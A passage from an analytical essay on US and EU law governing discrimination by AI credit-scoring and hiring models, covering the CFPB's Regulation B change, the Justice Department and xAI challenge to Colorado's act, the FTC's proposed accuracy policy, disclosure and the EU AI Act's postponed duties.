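Federal credit law has changed in a similar way. Since the 1970s, Regulation B had covered indirect discrimination, where a lender's neutral rule has discriminatory effects. The CFPB removed that coverage with effect from 21 July 2026 but kept the duty to send adverse action notices.

The bureau bases its argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids a lender to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers indirect discrimination, relying partly on a phrase about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which describes a result rather than a motive and has no equivalent in the credit statute. The rule is also consistent with an executive order of April 2025, in which President Trump told agencies to curb liability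 for indirect discrimination on the grounds that such liability pushes businesses to balance outcomes by race.

Opponents of the rule can point out that when Congress extended the act to race in 1976, committee reports endorsed the effects test that courts were already using in employment cases. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the regulation at the time, adopted that reading the following year, and Congress later amended the act without rejecting it. The textual argument against this reading is still serious, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the effects test applies to credit. Under a 2024 decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the court hearing the challenge to the rule could still find that the act covers indirect discrimination.

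The practical objection is harder to answer. In 1976 a loan officer's reasons might have revealed much about discrimination, but a notice today leaves out the minor inputs through which a complex model can disadvantage a group. The bureau has kept the notice requirement, which is the part of the law worst at detecting this, and dropped the part designed for that purpose. It has also weakened regulators' examinations, the pressure that mattered most to lenders in practice.

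The Fair Housing Act still prohibits indirect discrimination in mortgage lending, and federal employment law has expressly prohibited it in hiring since 1991. Some states go further than federal law. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on indirect discrimination in December 2025 that extend to credit, and Massachusetts used its consumer protection law against Earnest. Our lender makes personal loans, so its ratio of 0.70 now creates legal risk mainly under state law, and the amount of risk depends on where its applicants live.

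### The claim that preventing discrimination is discrimination

The argument behind these changes is that a duty to prevent indirect discrimination is itself unlawful. The Justice Department made this argument when it joined xAI's suit on 24 April 2026. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) said Colorado's 2024 act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex, and because it exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity or redress past wrongs.

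The department argued in its complaint that the duty would lead to discrimination. Companies would have to monitor their systems' results, and real results always contain some disparities. A company that feared liability would adjust its system until the disparities disappeared, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". One such adjustment would be a lower cut-off for group B.

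The pressure described in the complaint exists, and relieving it this way is discriminatory, but the complaint is wrong to treat this as the only way. The lender could drop irrelevant inputs or search for a less discriminatory model, and neither would give an applicant a different score because of her race. The 2024 act required reasonable care, not equal approval rates, and its definition covered only disparities that were already unlawful. A lender would have had a good answer if it could show that its gap reflected real differences in repayment and that it had looked for a better model.

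The challenge to the exemption is stronger. A state that forbids algorithmic discrimination but allows it when the aim is diversity is permitting some race-conscious treatment, and the Supreme Court has become much more hostile to laws that do so since its 2023 decision on university admissions. But a court could strike down the exemption and leave the duty of care in place.

The wider argument predates AI. In a 2009 employment case, Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that the US Supreme Court would one day have to decide whether laws against indirect discrimination are compatible with equal protection. In 2015, the Court accepted claims of indirect discrimination in housing. It warned that remedies imposing racial targets might raise constitutional difficulties, but it did not find the claims themselves unconstitutional.

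xAI (2026) added a free-speech argument in its own complaint, which describes the 2024 act as an attempt to embed the state's preferred views in AI systems. That might have some force if Colorado had told Grok what to say about racial justice. The act was about decisions on loans, jobs and housing, where a score is less like an opinion addressed to the public than like the decision of the loan officer it replaces, which discrimination law has governed for half a century.

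Colorado has repealed the law that xAI challenged, so the courts may not have to rule on it. EPIC expected the repeal to make some or all of xAI's claims moot, because the replacement law has no duty to prevent disparities and no exemption for diversity.

### Is it deceptive to correct a biased model?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has gone further and used transparency as an argument against non-discrimination. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On 1 July 2026 it released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

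The FTC bases its reasoning on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that users reasonably expect an AI system to aim at accuracy, so a company that secretly steers the system towards another goal deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. It concludes that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict, and gives Colorado's law as an example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, points out that Colorado had already repealed that law by then.

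The FTC's position is reasonable for some corrections. The hiring model described earlier rewarded long hair because women had more of it. An employer who bought that model to predict who would be a good employee, without being told about that correction, would have been misled about what the score meant.

But the statement holds only if every correction to a model's output makes it less accurate, which critics dispute. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center says it is false that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. Beaudet, reporting the comments of the Digital Chamber, a trade association, gives the example of a facial recognition system that works well on white faces and badly on Black ones. The system needs fine-tuning to recognise both equally well, and this tuning reduces bias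 by making the system more accurate.

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The British medical school's program shows why "accurate" is hard to define. Its output accurately reflected what the school's biased staff would have decided, but not who would make a good doctor. Correcting that output would have brought an applicant who expected a fair assessment closer to getting one.

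A smaller gap does not always mean lower accuracy either when the target is sound, as the search among random forests showed. The effect of a correction on accuracy should be measured for each model.

The proposal also treats deliberate changes more harshly than neglect. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC does not regard hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as deceptive in themselves, because they come from technical limits rather than design decisions. A company could conclude that leaving its model's errors alone is safer than fixing them, even if the model wrongly flagged creditworthy people in group B more often than in group A.

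### How far disclosure removes the conflict

The FTC accepts in its own text that a company can avoid deception by truthfully stating its model's aims, and this is the best answer to the agency's claim of conflict. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous.

So a company could obey both a state discrimination law and Section 5 by disclosing what it had done. Our lender might state on its application page that it tests its models for gaps between groups and, among models that predict repayment about equally well, uses the one with the smallest gap. Nobody who read that would be deceived. If a company can comply with both laws, a court has less reason to find that one overrides the other. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of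 the federal one, but that is harder to argue when the purpose is as broad as preventing deception.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required something close to this disclosure. Most companies using high-risk systems would have had to explain on their websites how they managed the risk of discrimination. A line on a website might not be conspicuous enough for the FTC, but a state could fix that by requiring a more prominent notice. The replacement act dropped both the disclosure requirement and the duty to manage that risk.

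Disclosure does expose the lender to risk under discrimination law. A refused applicant in group A could use the statement to claim direct discrimination, and she might win on the Justice Department's view of the law. A lender that followed both agencies could not correct its model in secret and would risk a lawsuit if it disclosed the correction, so its safest course would be to make none. Transparency reveals this conflict between two ideas of non-discrimination, one about treatment and one about results, but does not cause it.

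The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the statement, and the FTC (2026) accepted them until 31 July. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), signed by eight other organisations, urged the agency to withdraw it. The FTC's statement is a proposal, and even a final version would only announce how the agency reads Section 5. A court would have to decide whether that reading is right and whether it displaces any state's law. A proposal can still influence companies, since a cautious legal department may stop a bias correction long before a judge considers the matter.

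### Europe keeps both and postpones both

The European Union's AI Act imposes both requirements. The provider of a credit-scoring system must examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and design the system so that the lender can interpret its output. The lender must tell applicants that it uses the system. Before using it, the lender must also assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights, including which groups it might harm. This resembles the impact assessment that Colorado abolished.

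None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation that introduced Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to look for bias, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for credit, hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In practice, the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts on the same dates. But a general duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, began in August 2026, so the simplest form of transparency became mandatory before checks for bias.

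The delay matters less than it would in Colorado because the AI Act is not the main source of either requirement. The GDPR already entitles people to an explanation of fully automated decisions, and EU directives from 2000 and 2004 forbid indirect discrimination by race and sex in access to goods and services, including loans. A woman refused by our lender could rely on both protections today.

She would still have trouble proving her case. The directives shift the burden of proof to the lender, but only after she has established facts that suggest discrimination. The AI Act's duties, which apply from December 2027, are meant to make companies produce such evidence before anyone complains.
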